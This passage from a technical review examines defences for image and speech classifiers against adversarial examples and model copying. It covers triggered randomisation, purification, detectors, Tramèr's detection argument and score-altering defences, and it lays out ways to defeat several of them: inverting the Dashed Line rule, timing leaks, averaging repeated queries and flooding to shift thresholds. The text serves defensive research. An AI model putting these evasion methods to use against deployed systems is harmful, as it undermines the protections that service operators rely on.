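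In the main experiment, the KnockoffNets attack sent 50,000 ImageNet pictures to a classifier of 17 kinds of flower in order to clone it. With the triggered defence in place, the clone was only 14.3% accurate, compared with about 6% for guessing. Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts the answers to every query, left the clone 63.6% accurate while doing the same harm to ordinary users.

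The defence substantially lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary flowers, from 98.2% to 91.1%. The paper's summary also includes a loss of under half a percentage point, alongside a reduction in clone accuracy of up to 40%, but the 14.3% figure comes from the setting with the larger loss.

The loss is large because a false alarm almost guarantees a wrong answer. If the second network is always wrong, a 7.1-point loss means the trigger fired on at least 7.1% of ordinary pictures. If a perturbation had instead lowered accuracy on that 7.1% by 20 points, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.4 points.

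Randomising the input would therefore harm users less, but it would probably do much less to stop copying. A slightly noisy picture usually still gets its original label, and the attacker can train on those labels. Even heavily distorted answers can contain useful information. In the tests of Prediction Poisoning, clones of the digit and flower classifiers were still nearly 50% accurate when the distortion was strong enough to reduce the defended classifier's own accuracy to zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that the distorted answers remained correlated with the true ones, whereas the answers from their second network do not.

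The paper discusses attackers who know about the defence but does not test the defence against them. Such an attacker could keep only the high-confidence answers, since those probably came from the real classifier. The paper argues that few of the attacker's queries would get high-confidence answers, and that the operator could make the two networks' confidence look alike.

The defence also assumes that the attacker lacks suitable pictures. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) says that the defence works only if this is true, and that it also reduces accuracy for ordinary users. The assumption is plausible for a specialised medical classifier, but less so for one that recognises cats and cars, because anyone can collect photographs of those. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises existing defences against model copying more generally for the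 amount of computation they need and their poor trade-offs.

Newer defences also deal with attackers who generate their own queries and need no pictures. *MisGUIDE* (2024), which reports better protection than Adaptive Misinformation, lowered the accuracy of one such attacker's clone from 88.4% to 22.5%. Against another attacker, which used only labels, it lowered clone accuracy from 87.5% to 27.3%. On CIFAR-10, *MISLEADER* (2025) reduced clone accuracy by 42 to 47 points when attackers saw the class probabilities, but by just 8 to 14 points when they saw only labels. The attacks and settings differ, so it is unclear how well the newer methods work against copying from labels alone.

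### Comparing answers before and after a change

An unfamiliarity trigger works poorly on finished adversarial examples, which may look familiar and receive confident answers. Many detectors instead assume that an attacker tunes the perturbation precisely to the classifier, so a small further change may spoil its effect. They alter the input, query the classifier again and measure how much its answer changes.

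Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use this test to protect systems that distinguish real from synthetic speech. Their tool is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. Adding noise to an input and letting such a model clean it up is called diffusion purification, and it can remove an attacker's perturbation along with the added noise. Write $s(x)$ for the system's score that a recording is genuine and $P_{\text{light}}$ for a light purification. The trigger is then

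$$T(x)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad |s(x)-s(P_{\text{light}}(x))| > \tau.$$

The system purifies flagged recordings again, much more strongly, and leaves the others unchanged, because strong purification can erase the faint artefacts that reveal synthetic speech. Kayhan and Yan compared their method with nine others on three speech detectors and found that it gave the best protection, hardly affected unattacked recordings and still worked against an attacker who knew about it.

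The operator can set the threshold without examples of attacks. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes how to do this for systems that recognise a person's voice. The operator measures the score changes on clean recordings and chooses the threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. This method detected attacks well with most of the purifiers tested.

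Other detectors compare more than a single score. *FlowPure* (2025) describes one called BEYOND, which makes several altered copies of a picture and checks whether they keep the same label and a similar internal representation.

Compressed photos are a serious problem for such tests. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector that applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and measures how much the score changes. The score change separated adversarial pictures from clean fakes when the detector used the model that the attacker had targeted, but not when it used other models. It also failed to separate adversarial pictures from genuine photos saved as JPEGs at quality 80. Foggy photos might also cause trouble, because a small change can move the scores a lot when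 the classifier is unsure.

TaintRadar (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*) applies the same before-and-after idea to visible attacks, such as a printed patch or patterned glasses. It estimates which region contributed most to the label, covers that region and measures how far the original label drops in the classifier's ranking. Covering an adversarial patch removes most of the support for the wrong label. An ordinary object has several informative parts, such as a cat's ears and tail, so its label drops less. In scene classification, the system caught over 93% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 6%, with about 80 milliseconds of extra processing. In face recognition, it caught over 73% of attacks designed to fool the classifier about particular people.

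### Inspecting gradients

A detector can also compute how steeply the classifier's answer changes around a picture. GRED, the published system most like triggered input randomisation, does this first, then randomises only the pictures it flags. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) bases GRED on input sensitivity, which is the gradient of the training penalty for the label the classifier has just predicted.

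With two classes, a short calculation shows what this measures. If the predicted class has probability $p$ and logit $z_m$, and its rival has logit $z_n$, the size of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla_x(-\log p)\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla_x(z_m-z_n)\|.$$

The factor $1-p$ is 0.45 just past the decision boundary, where confidence might be 55%, and 0.001 where confidence is 99.9%. So unless the other factor varies a lot, high input sensitivity is largely another sign of low confidence.

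The results fit this reading. GRED combines two small networks, one trained on input sensitivity and one on the images themselves, and uses the prediction of whichever is more confident. The table gives their accuracy in distinguishing adversarial from clean CIFAR-10 images, where random guessing would give 50%. The attackers had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector.

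| Attack (untargeted) | Input sensitivity | Picture itself | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 95.4% | 50.3% | 95.4% |
| C&W | 95.8% | 50.3% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 96.6% | 50.5% | 96.6% |
| FGSM | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 50.5% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

DeepFool, C&W and DDN look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they usually stop just across the decision boundary. PGD uses its distortion allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label, and the gradient signal is then useless. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of distortion limit, but the classifier's confidence in the wrong label seems a simpler explanation.

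The same difference may explain why some defenders treat stability as suspicious. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) protects CLIP, a large image model, by adding the defender's own perturbation to some pictures. The defence measures how far the model's representation of a picture drifts and withholds the perturbation if the drift is above a threshold, so it acts on unusually stable pictures. A low threshold preserves accuracy on clean pictures but leaves most adversarial ones untreated, and raising it treats more of them but lowers clean accuracy. Kayhan and Yan's speech system instead triggers on a large change. An attacker who can choose how far past the boundary to go may be able to avoid whichever test the operator uses.

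Once GRED has flagged a picture, it randomly replaces some of the pixels with the highest input sensitivity, using values drawn from a normal distribution that matches the picture's brightness. A copy of the classifier, fine-tuned on pictures altered this way, then classifies the picture. In a preliminary test, setting the 5% most sensitive pixels to zero cut the success rate of DeepFool's adversarial examples from 100% to 64%. Zeroing 10% cut it only to 78%, because the damage also harmed recognition.

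The fine-tuned copy correctly labelled 86% to 90% of adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures and 70% to 87% of those from a 20-class subset of ImageNet. On equal mixtures of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 pictures, the whole system scored 93% to 95%. But the undefended classifier had scored exactly 50% on those mixtures, so the clean pictures in them were all ones it already labelled correctly. It scored 84% on the full CIFAR-10 test set. An operator therefore cannot use the 93% to 95% to predict accuracy on clean pictures.

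The protection was much weaker when attackers also had full access to the detector. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool succeeded on 73% of pictures and a targeted version of DDN succeeded on all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues object that DeepFool had to make visible changes and that DDN took 40 hours. But DDN attacked 10,000 pictures in that time, or about 14 seconds each, and its average Euclidean distortion rose only from 0.45 to 0.62.

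### Cleaning only the flagged inputs

The usual reason for purifying selectively is that purification damages ordinary inputs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes an extreme case, the screens that AI agents read. Diffusion purifiers often shrink images to 256 by 256 pixels, which destroys small text, and repeatedly purifying the same screen can lead to different answers.

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) is an early design that combines detection with cleaning. According to *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), MagNet discards the inputs that its detector flags and cleans the rest. DDAD instead cleans the flagged inputs and sends the others straight to the classifier.

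Its trigger compares a batch of incoming pictures with a batch of known clean ones. The comparison uses a function $k$ that measures how similar two pictures are. Write $\bar k_{\text{clean}}$ for the average similarity between two clean pictures, $\bar k_{\text{new}}$ for the average between two incoming ones, and $\bar k_{\text{cross}}$ for the average between a clean picture and an incoming one. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

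$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k_{\text{clean}} + \bar k_{\text{new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{cross}}.$$

If both batches come from the same source, pictures are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues train $k$ to separate clean from adversarial pictures. When the result exceeds a threshold, a denoising network cleans the whole batch.

The table compares DDAD with two diffusion purifiers that run on every input, DiffPure and a later method by Lee and Kim. The attackers had full access to each model and could change every pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

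| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDAD | 94% | 68% | 79% | 54% |
| DiffPure | 90% | 47% | 71% | 39% |
| Lee and Kim | 90% | 56% | 71% | 42% |

DDAD's robust accuracy on ImageNet is unusually high. For comparison, *NADD* (2026) reports 44.23% for a newer always-on purifier and claims this is a record for diffusion purification and adversarial training, although the two tests may have used different settings.

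But DDAD needs batches of about 100 pictures to work reliably, and its main results come from batches that were either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. If an attacker sends one finished adversarial example to a busy service, it will be batched with other people's pictures. When only a small share of a batch was adversarial, the test often classified the whole batch as clean. As that share rose to 30%, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from over 90% to about 80%. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a trigger would work on single queries.

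Zhang and colleagues argue that if attackers make adversarial pictures statistically closer to clean ones to avoid detection, the classifier will make fewer mistakes. They prove that the error rate on adversarial pictures is at most the error rate on clean pictures plus the statistical distance between the two groups. An effective attack must therefore be distinguishable from clean data in principle. But the only distinguishing feature might be that the classifier gets the attacked pictures wrong, which the operator cannot check without knowing the right answers, so the theorem does not guarantee that any practical statistic will detect the attack.

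The operator can also vary the strength of the cleaning instead of switching it on and off. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that estimates which change would make a picture more typical of clean data, and how steeply its typicality would rise. A steep slope suggests an atypical picture, so the method adds more noise before cleaning. On a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, the slope grew steadily with the size of the attacker's distortion. Too much noise can also cause errors. One picture of a dog came out as a frog at the standard noise level but as a dog at 60% of that level. The foggy street would probably receive strong cleaning too, because the slope measures distance from the training data, not hostile intent.

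Selective cleaning is less common for text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a method that hides some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps, and another that adds noise to the classifier's internal representation of the text and then removes it. Both clean every input. *MaskPure* (2024), which also masks and refills every text at random, reports earlier results for the word-hiding method on film reviews and news stories. When an attacker could choose among 50 synonyms per word, robust accuracy was 51% on one collection and 35% on the other. With 12 synonyms, it was 82% and 62%. Clean accuracy was 93% and 91%.

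### Why reliable detection would be a breakthrough

Detectors have a poor record against determined attackers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of them and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Some detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection.

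Suppose a detector can refuse to answer. It is robust on a clean picture $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every picture within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either refuses or gives the right label. From such a detector one can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$:

1. The attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and submits the result, $\hat x$.
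2. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the new classifier returns its label, which is correct.
3. If the detector refuses, the new classifier searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ itself is in range.
4. Any picture it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector accepts it, so its label is correct.

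The construction works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which step 4 uses. Adversarial patches are usually measured by the number of adjacent altered pixels, which does not obey this inequality, so the theorem does not establish how hard patches are to detect.

The search in step 3 is far too slow for a real neural network, so a good detector does not yield a practical robust classifier, and efficient detection could still be easier than efficient classification. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust even with unlimited computing time at prediction. Current methods seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra training data. A strong detection claim should therefore be about as surprising as the equivalent classification claim.

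By this standard, 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, classifier and detector results matched closely. One classifier had 39% guaranteed accuracy at 4/255, and one detector had 37% at 8/255.

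Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) later proved, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all defenders limited to roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, or a defence that withstands all attackers limited to roughly the square root of the defender's. The result does not establish which applies to photographs. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that extra computation after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger for some specially constructed generative tasks, where a question has many valid answers. Their paper reworks Gluch and Goldwasser's *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025).

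### Catching the search or catching the result

Tramèr's argument applies to a trigger if we imagine the service refusing flagged queries instead of randomising them. Suppose a trigger fires on 5% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and misses 5% of adversarial examples within a Euclidean distance of 3, and the classifier mislabels 5% of clean pictures. Adding the three error rates, as Tramèr does, gives a robust accuracy of at least 85%. That would imply a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.5. The best known classifier had 30% at a similar distance, so anyone who claims such a trigger should expect scepticism.

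Triggered randomisation must do more than detect suspicious inputs, because it still has to classify them. After the trigger fires, the perturbation must restore the correct label, and it may fail when the attacker has pushed the image far past the decision boundary.

The theorem assumes an attacker who can find any undetected adversarial example within the distance limit, however rare it is and however many queries it takes. But a trigger aimed at the search may miss many of these examples and still be useful if an attacker who relies on the service's answers seldom finds one.

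This difference affects the trigger rate an operator needs. If a trigger independently stops 90% of finished adversarial examples, an attacker who has prepared ten can expect one to get through. If it randomises the answers to 90% of the queries in a search, only a tenth of the attacker's answers are reliable, and the attacker may not know which. Similarly, to stop someone copying the classifier, a trigger only has to randomise enough of the 50,000 answers to ruin the copy.

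## What ordinary users lose, and whether changing only the scores costs less

Papers usually report a trigger's effect on ordinary users as a single drop in clean accuracy. That drop is the trigger rate multiplied by the accuracy lost on the inputs that set off the trigger. Zimmer and colleagues published enough detail about the confidence trigger to estimate the two factors separately.

### How often the trigger fires on ordinary pictures

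About 80% of the correctly classified pictures in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had a confidence above 0.5, and about 90% of those in CIFAR-10 were above 0.9. These figures exclude misclassified pictures, which also set off the trigger when their confidence is low.

On ImageNet, the classifier labels 81% of pictures correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, a fifth of those, or 16% of all pictures, fall below the threshold. The 19% that it mislabels add between zero and 19 points, so the trigger rate is between 16% and 35%. It is probably about a third, because a well-calibrated classifier is right less than half of the time when its confidence is below 0.5, so at least as many wrong answers as right ones would fall below the threshold. The corresponding ranges are 24% to 52% for CIFAR-100 at the same threshold and 11% to 15% for CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 0.9.

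Similarity triggers fire on only about 0.1% of ordinary pictures in the standard tests, but a confidence trigger fires much more often on a difficult dataset.

### A small average and a concentrated loss

The next table combines these rates with the clean accuracy that Zimmer and colleagues measured for triggered noise of 0.05. The noise can lower accuracy only on pictures that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly, so the last column divides the drop in accuracy by the share of such pictures below the threshold.

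| Dataset and threshold | Correct and below the threshold | Drop in clean accuracy | Correct answers lost among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 9.5% of all pictures | 2 points | 21% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 12% | 2 points | 17% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 16% | 2 points | 12% |

The published accuracies are whole percentages, so a drop of two points could be anything from one to three, and the figures in the last column are equally rough. Still, a two-point drop on CIFAR-10 means losing about one in five of the correct answers on images that were hard for the classifier.

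Pictures below the threshold would lose just as much accuracy under always-on noise. The trigger helps by leaving pictures above the threshold unperturbed. Always-on noise of 0.05 lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, and about 11 of the 13 come from those pictures.

Hard pictures are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. If the perturbation lowers accuracy by 15 points on the inputs that trigger it, and 10% of all inputs do, the average loss is 1.5 points. Suppose also that one user in twenty has an old camera and sends dim photographs, 60% of which set off the trigger. Those users lose 9 points, and the others lose 1.1. An operator who checks only the average would miss this difference, so it makes sense to measure the trigger rate separately for each group of users, type of camera and class of object.

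Noise can also make the classifier confidently wrong about a picture it was originally unsure about. A user who sends low-confidence results to a human reviewer would then not send that picture for review. Returning the original confidence with the new label would warn the user, but it would also give an attacker a score unaffected by the noise.

### Computing time and delay

A confidence trigger runs the classifier on the unaltered image, then again on a perturbed copy if the trigger fires. With a trigger rate of $b$, the average query takes $1+b$ passes through the network, or 1.1 passes at a 10% trigger rate and about 1.3 at the rate estimated for ImageNet. Always-on noise needs only one pass, so the trigger preserves more accuracy but uses more computation.

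The average again doesn't show how uneven the delay is. At a 10% trigger rate, the median response time doesn't change, but the tenth of queries that set off the trigger take about twice as long. Applications that send several pictures at once are delayed more often. If a page needs labels for ten unrelated pictures before it can load, the chance that at least one sets off the trigger is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

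An attacker can overload the service by sending many queries that trigger the second pass, such as blends of two photographs, which often have low confidence and are easy to produce in bulk. If such queries made up half of the traffic, the average would rise from 1.1 passes per query to 1.55, and the operator would need 41% more computing capacity to handle the same number of queries. The usual limits on queries per account reduce this risk.

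The delay can also reveal that the trigger has fired, even if the service returns only labels. Suppose a pass takes 10 milliseconds and network delays vary with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. A single response time is too noisy to show the extra pass reliably, but the average of 64 repeats has a standard deviation of 2.5 milliseconds, which is small enough to expose it. The attacker then knows which side of the confidence threshold the picture is on. The operator can hide this by delaying every answer to match the slow ones, or by running both passes in parallel, which means computing two passes for every query. No published study appears to have measured these delays or the leak for a confidence trigger.

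### When real conditions drift

An operator chooses the threshold using test pictures, but users may later send pictures that differ from them. Fog, a dirty lens or a new camera can lower the classifier's confidence in pictures it still labels correctly. With two classes, for example, a logit gap of 3 gives 95% confidence and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If fog narrows the gap from 3 to 2, confidence falls below a threshold of 90% and the picture sets off the trigger. As more pictures set off the trigger, the defence approaches always-on randomisation, and it adds noise to pictures that are already poor.

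Other kinds of drift can lower accuracy much more than confidence. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers to recognise broad categories, then tested them on subtypes left out of the training data. On 25 broad ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

For comparison, Su and colleagues degraded pictures of the familiar subtypes with standard corruptions until accuracy fell as much as it had on the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four collections, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted pictures and by 9.9 on the unfamiliar subtypes. A confidence trigger would therefore react more to bad weather than to new kinds of object. The defence does less extra harm when the objects are new, but the operator cannot rely on a rising trigger rate to show that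 the classifier has become unreliable. A trigger based on unfamiliarity would not help much either, since Su and colleagues found that standard out-of-distribution scores flagged the new subtypes only weakly.

Temperature scaling, which Zimmer's group uses to put confidence on a common scale, also becomes less accurate as conditions change. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that calibration can worsen even when accuracy is partly preserved. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that, on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, calibration error rose steadily with corruption severity for every method tested, and that temperature scaling did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

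Newer methods reduce the problem. *TrustMix* (2026) describes one that needs only ordinary pictures for calibration. It had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at the highest level of corruption.

However, better calibration would make the trigger fire more often under drift, because an overconfident classifier's mistakes can score too high to set it off. A perfectly calibrated classifier with 61% accuracy has an average confidence of 61%. With 25 classes, confidence can't be lower than 4%, so for the average to be 61%, at least a quarter of the pictures would have to fall below a threshold of 0.8.

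The operator could instead keep adjusting the threshold so that the trigger always fires on, say, the least confident 10% of recent queries. This would limit how much users lose, but an attacker could then flood the service with very low-confidence pictures, which would lower the threshold and leave the attacker's other queries unperturbed.

### Different answers to the same question

A user who submits the same picture twice may get two different labels. If noise leaves the label unchanged 70% of the time and otherwise changes it to one particular alternative, two answers disagree with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3$, or 42%. This makes it harder to investigate a complaint or reproduce a test, and a user may resubmit a picture until the service gives the label they want.

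The operator could compute the noise from the picture and a secret key, so that identical files always get identical noise. But saving the photograph again in another format would change the file and could change the answer. Fu and colleagues call inconsistent answers to the same input "generally undesirable", and their own defence is deterministic by design. It leaves the input unchanged and alters only the scores.

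### Keeping the label and altering the scores

A service's clean accuracy cannot fall if it always returns the label the undefended classifier would have output. Four recent defences use this approach against score-based attackers, and none needs a trigger.

**Random logit scaling.** Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a random positive number $m$, which they draw afresh for each query. The ratio of any two class probabilities then becomes

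$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

The order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between their probabilities change. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, an $m$ of 0.5 turns them into 55% and 45%, while an $m$ of 10 turns them into 98% and 2%. The attacker can't easily tell whether a change in the scores came from the picture or from $m$.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (AAA; Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a fixed rule instead of randomness to change the logit margin, the gap between the two largest logits, which reaches zero at the decision boundary. The rule divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6 and makes the returned margin rise as the true margin falls within each one. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the returned margin rises from 0 to 6, so an attacker who is approaching the boundary appears to be moving away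 from it. A second version, AAA-sine, adds a smooth wave to the margin, so this reversal occurs only in places. For each query, AAA searches for logits that produce the misleading margin while keeping the confidence close to a calibrated value. These two aims can conflict, because a logit margin of 1 limits the confidence to 73%.

**Dashed Line Defense.** Fu and colleagues also divide the margins into intervals, but they cut each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two rules. If $r$ is the distance of the true margin above the start of its interval, the returned distance is

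$$1.8 + 0.7r \quad\text{or}\quad 1.8 - 0.3r,$$

depending on the strip. With their settings, true margins of 3.9, 3.8, 3.7 and 3.6 come back as 4.53, 0.66, 4.39 and 0.72. An attacker who moves from 3.9 to 3.8 sees a large improvement and accepts it. The next two steps, which are also improvements, look worse, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck.

Gradient Confusion, by Javeri and colleagues, uses the classifier's internal gradients to look for probabilities that stay fairly close to the true ones but make the attacker's estimated gradient point away from the true gradient. On ImageNet, it saves time by adjusting the probabilities of only 20 of the 1,000 classes for each query.

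All four defences leave accuracy practically unchanged. Javeri's group measured no loss for random logit scaling or Gradient Confusion and at most 0.3 points for AAA, while Dashed Line Defense preserves the label by design. The defences differ more in how much computation they add. Random logit scaling takes a single multiplication per logit, and Fu and colleagues describe their overhead as negligible. AAA runs 100 optimisation steps on the logits for each query, which Dashtbani's group warns could be a problem for real-time systems. Gradient Confusion adds about 15% to the classifier's running time, which is comparable to a trigger that fires on 15% of queries, except that it delays every user.

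### Protection against ordinary attacks

Javeri and colleagues tested three of the four defences against untargeted attacks that could make up to 1,000 queries and change each pixel value by at most 0.05. The table shows attack success rates. In this test, random logit scaling draws $m$ from between 0.5 and 10.

| Network and attack | No defence | Random logit scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
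|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Square | 99% | 47% | 43% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, SignHunter | 99% | 21% | 32% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, Bandit | 98% | 25% | 38% | 28% |
| ImageNet, Bandit | 87% | 48% | 38% | 36% |

In the same test, the Square attack succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 pictures against always-on input noise of 0.01. Altering the scores therefore protected better, without reducing accuracy. However, Gradient Confusion did worse than AAA-sine on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, where the Square attack succeeded 34% of the time against Gradient Confusion and 27% against AAA-sine.

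Dashtbani and colleagues tested random logit scaling on CIFAR-10 against attacks with 10,000 queries. Drawing $m$ from between 0.5 and 1,000 reduced SignHunter's success rate to 18% and Bandit's to 2%, but NES still succeeded on 73% of pictures and ZO-signSGD on 65%. Doubling the distortion limit raised the Square attack's success rate from 43% to 85%.

Chen and colleagues reported better results for AAA than these later tests did. A CIFAR-10 network with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under the Square attack, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model. They used 2,500 queries and a distortion limit of 8/255. The later tests allowed distortions about 1.6 times as large, which probably explains much of the difference.

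Many of the attacks that still succeed don't seem to depend on the scores. When the Square attack beat Gradient Confusion on CIFAR-10, it needed only 11 queries on average. Against the widest version of random logit scaling on ImageNet, it succeeded on 49% of pictures after an average of 14 queries. The attack starts with large random changes, and some of them evidently cross the decision boundary almost immediately. When that happens, a defence that preserves the classifier's label has to return the wrong label, however well it disguises the scores.

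### What happens to users who need the scores

Users want confidence scores from a classifier as well as labels. A medical service might accept predictions with confidence above 80% and send the rest to a doctor. If a picture's true probabilities are 60% and 40%, random logit scaling with $m$ between 0.5 and 10 reports a confidence above 80% on 69% of queries. The label doesn't change, but a wrong prediction can then be accepted without a doctor seeing it.

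Dashtbani's group measured the effect on calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.7% without a defence, 4.0% with this version of random logit scaling and 4.5% with the widest version. AAA-sine reduced it to 2.2%. Always-on input noise of 0.02 raised it to 4.5%, so perturbing inputs can damage the scores as much as random logit scaling does.

The 4.5% calibration error nearly matches the 4.47% of pictures that the classifier mislabels in this test, because a classifier that always reports 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate. When $m$ is drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000, it exceeds 10 about 99% of the time, which makes most predictions look almost certain. A service that returns probabilities at this setting gives users little more than the labels, and it misleads anyone who takes the probabilities seriously.

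A defence can be well calibrated on average and still give inaccurate individual scores. For each ImageNet picture, Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, which can total at most 2. The average total was 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion, compared with 0.11 for input noise of 0.01. A total of 0.58 means the defence moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. Gradient Confusion also exceeded its own limit of 0.5, perhaps because it rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

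A confidence trigger leaves the label and scores exact for pictures above the threshold, but both may be wrong for pictures below it. Which defence is better depends on the user. Someone who sorts holiday photographs by label loses nothing under random logit scaling, while someone who acts only on high confidence may prefer a trigger.

### Attackers who adjust to the altered scores

An attacker can defeat AAA's original design simply by accepting steps that appear to make things worse, because the returned margin rises as the true one falls. AAA-sine is meant to prevent this, but its returned margin moves with the true one in some places and against it in others, so an attacker can change direction whenever progress stops. Fu's group and Dashtbani's group both published attacks that work this way. Dashtbani's, the Pendulum attack, raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA-sine on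 CIFAR-10 from 46% to 81%, although successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

Fu and colleagues tested four search tactics on ImageNet with a budget of 2,500 queries. The standard tactic accepts only steps that appear to be improvements. The reversing tactic changes direction after 23 failures. The exploring tactic accepts half of all apparently worse steps, and simulated annealing accepts them with a probability that falls over time. The table shows the accuracy remaining after these attacks on 1,000 images that the undefended WideResNet-50 had labelled correctly.

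| Tactic | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2% | 53% | 73% | 52% | 72% |
| Reversing | 6% | 56% | 22% | 37% | 72% |
| Exploring | 36% | 53% | 71% | 56% | 65% |
| Simulated annealing | 58% | 56% | 62% | 56% | 61% |

Dashed Line Defense had the highest worst-case accuracy, 61%, eight points above input noise. The most effective tactic against it was simulated annealing, which makes poor use of the scores, since it left accuracy at 58% even with no defence. The defence therefore seems to have removed most of the help that scores normally give these attackers.

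An attacker who knows the settings could do much better. Within each interval, the rule $1.8+0.7r$ never gives less than 1.8 and the rule $1.8-0.3r$ never gives more, so the returned value shows which rule applied. A value of 0.66 must come from the second rule, so the true distance is $(1.8-0.66)/0.3=3.8$. Fu and colleagues' claim that the attacker cannot tell which rule applied is therefore true only while the settings remain secret. None of their four tactics involves trying to undo the rule.

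The paper rejects a version that chooses between the rules at random, because an attacker can repeat a query until both answers appear and then use the larger one as a reliable guide. If the rules are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, although the paper's formula gives five.

Repeated queries also weaken random logit scaling. When Dashtbani and colleagues averaged ten answers at every step of the Square attack, the attack's success rate against the version with $m$ up to 10 rose from 40% to 55%, and with 100 answers it reached 74%. Random logit scaling still resisted averaging better than the input and output noise they tested.

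Averaging may not be necessary, because the random factor $m$ cancels out of ratios between logit gaps. If the three largest logits are 5, 3 and 1, the gap between the first two is half the gap between the first and third, whatever the value of $m$. This ratio falls to zero when the two leading classes tie, so an attacker could use it to guide a search that the randomness doesn't affect. The attacker would need at least three classes and precise scores. Dashtbani's group gave its attackers the scaled logits needed to compute the ratio, but did not test such an attack.

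The evidence on adaptive attacks against Gradient Confusion is thin. Averaging and the Pendulum attack succeeded on 24% and 30% of ImageNet pictures with the ViT-B/16 network, compared with 34% for the ordinary Square attack. Neither was really adapted to Gradient Confusion, because the defence gives the same answer every time, so averaging only wastes queries, and the Pendulum attack targets the waves in AAA-sine.

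The theory behind Gradient Confusion also fits the measurements poorly. Under the theory, protection is greatest when the attacker's estimated gradient is more than 90 degrees from the true one. Javeri's group measured average angles on ten ImageNet pictures that ranged from 24 to 84 degrees, with many near 50. An attacker who is off by 50 degrees misjudges whether a small random step raises or lowers the true margin about 28% of the time (50/180), but small steps in the estimated direction still lower it. Some other effect, such as sudden jumps in the returned scores, may be stopping many of the attacks.

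### Why altered scores cannot stop a label-only attack

All these defences leave the decision boundary unchanged, so the halving search between the cat and the bird would receive the same labels and end with the same adversarial example. Fu and colleagues say that their method "neither helps nor harms" against label-only attacks.

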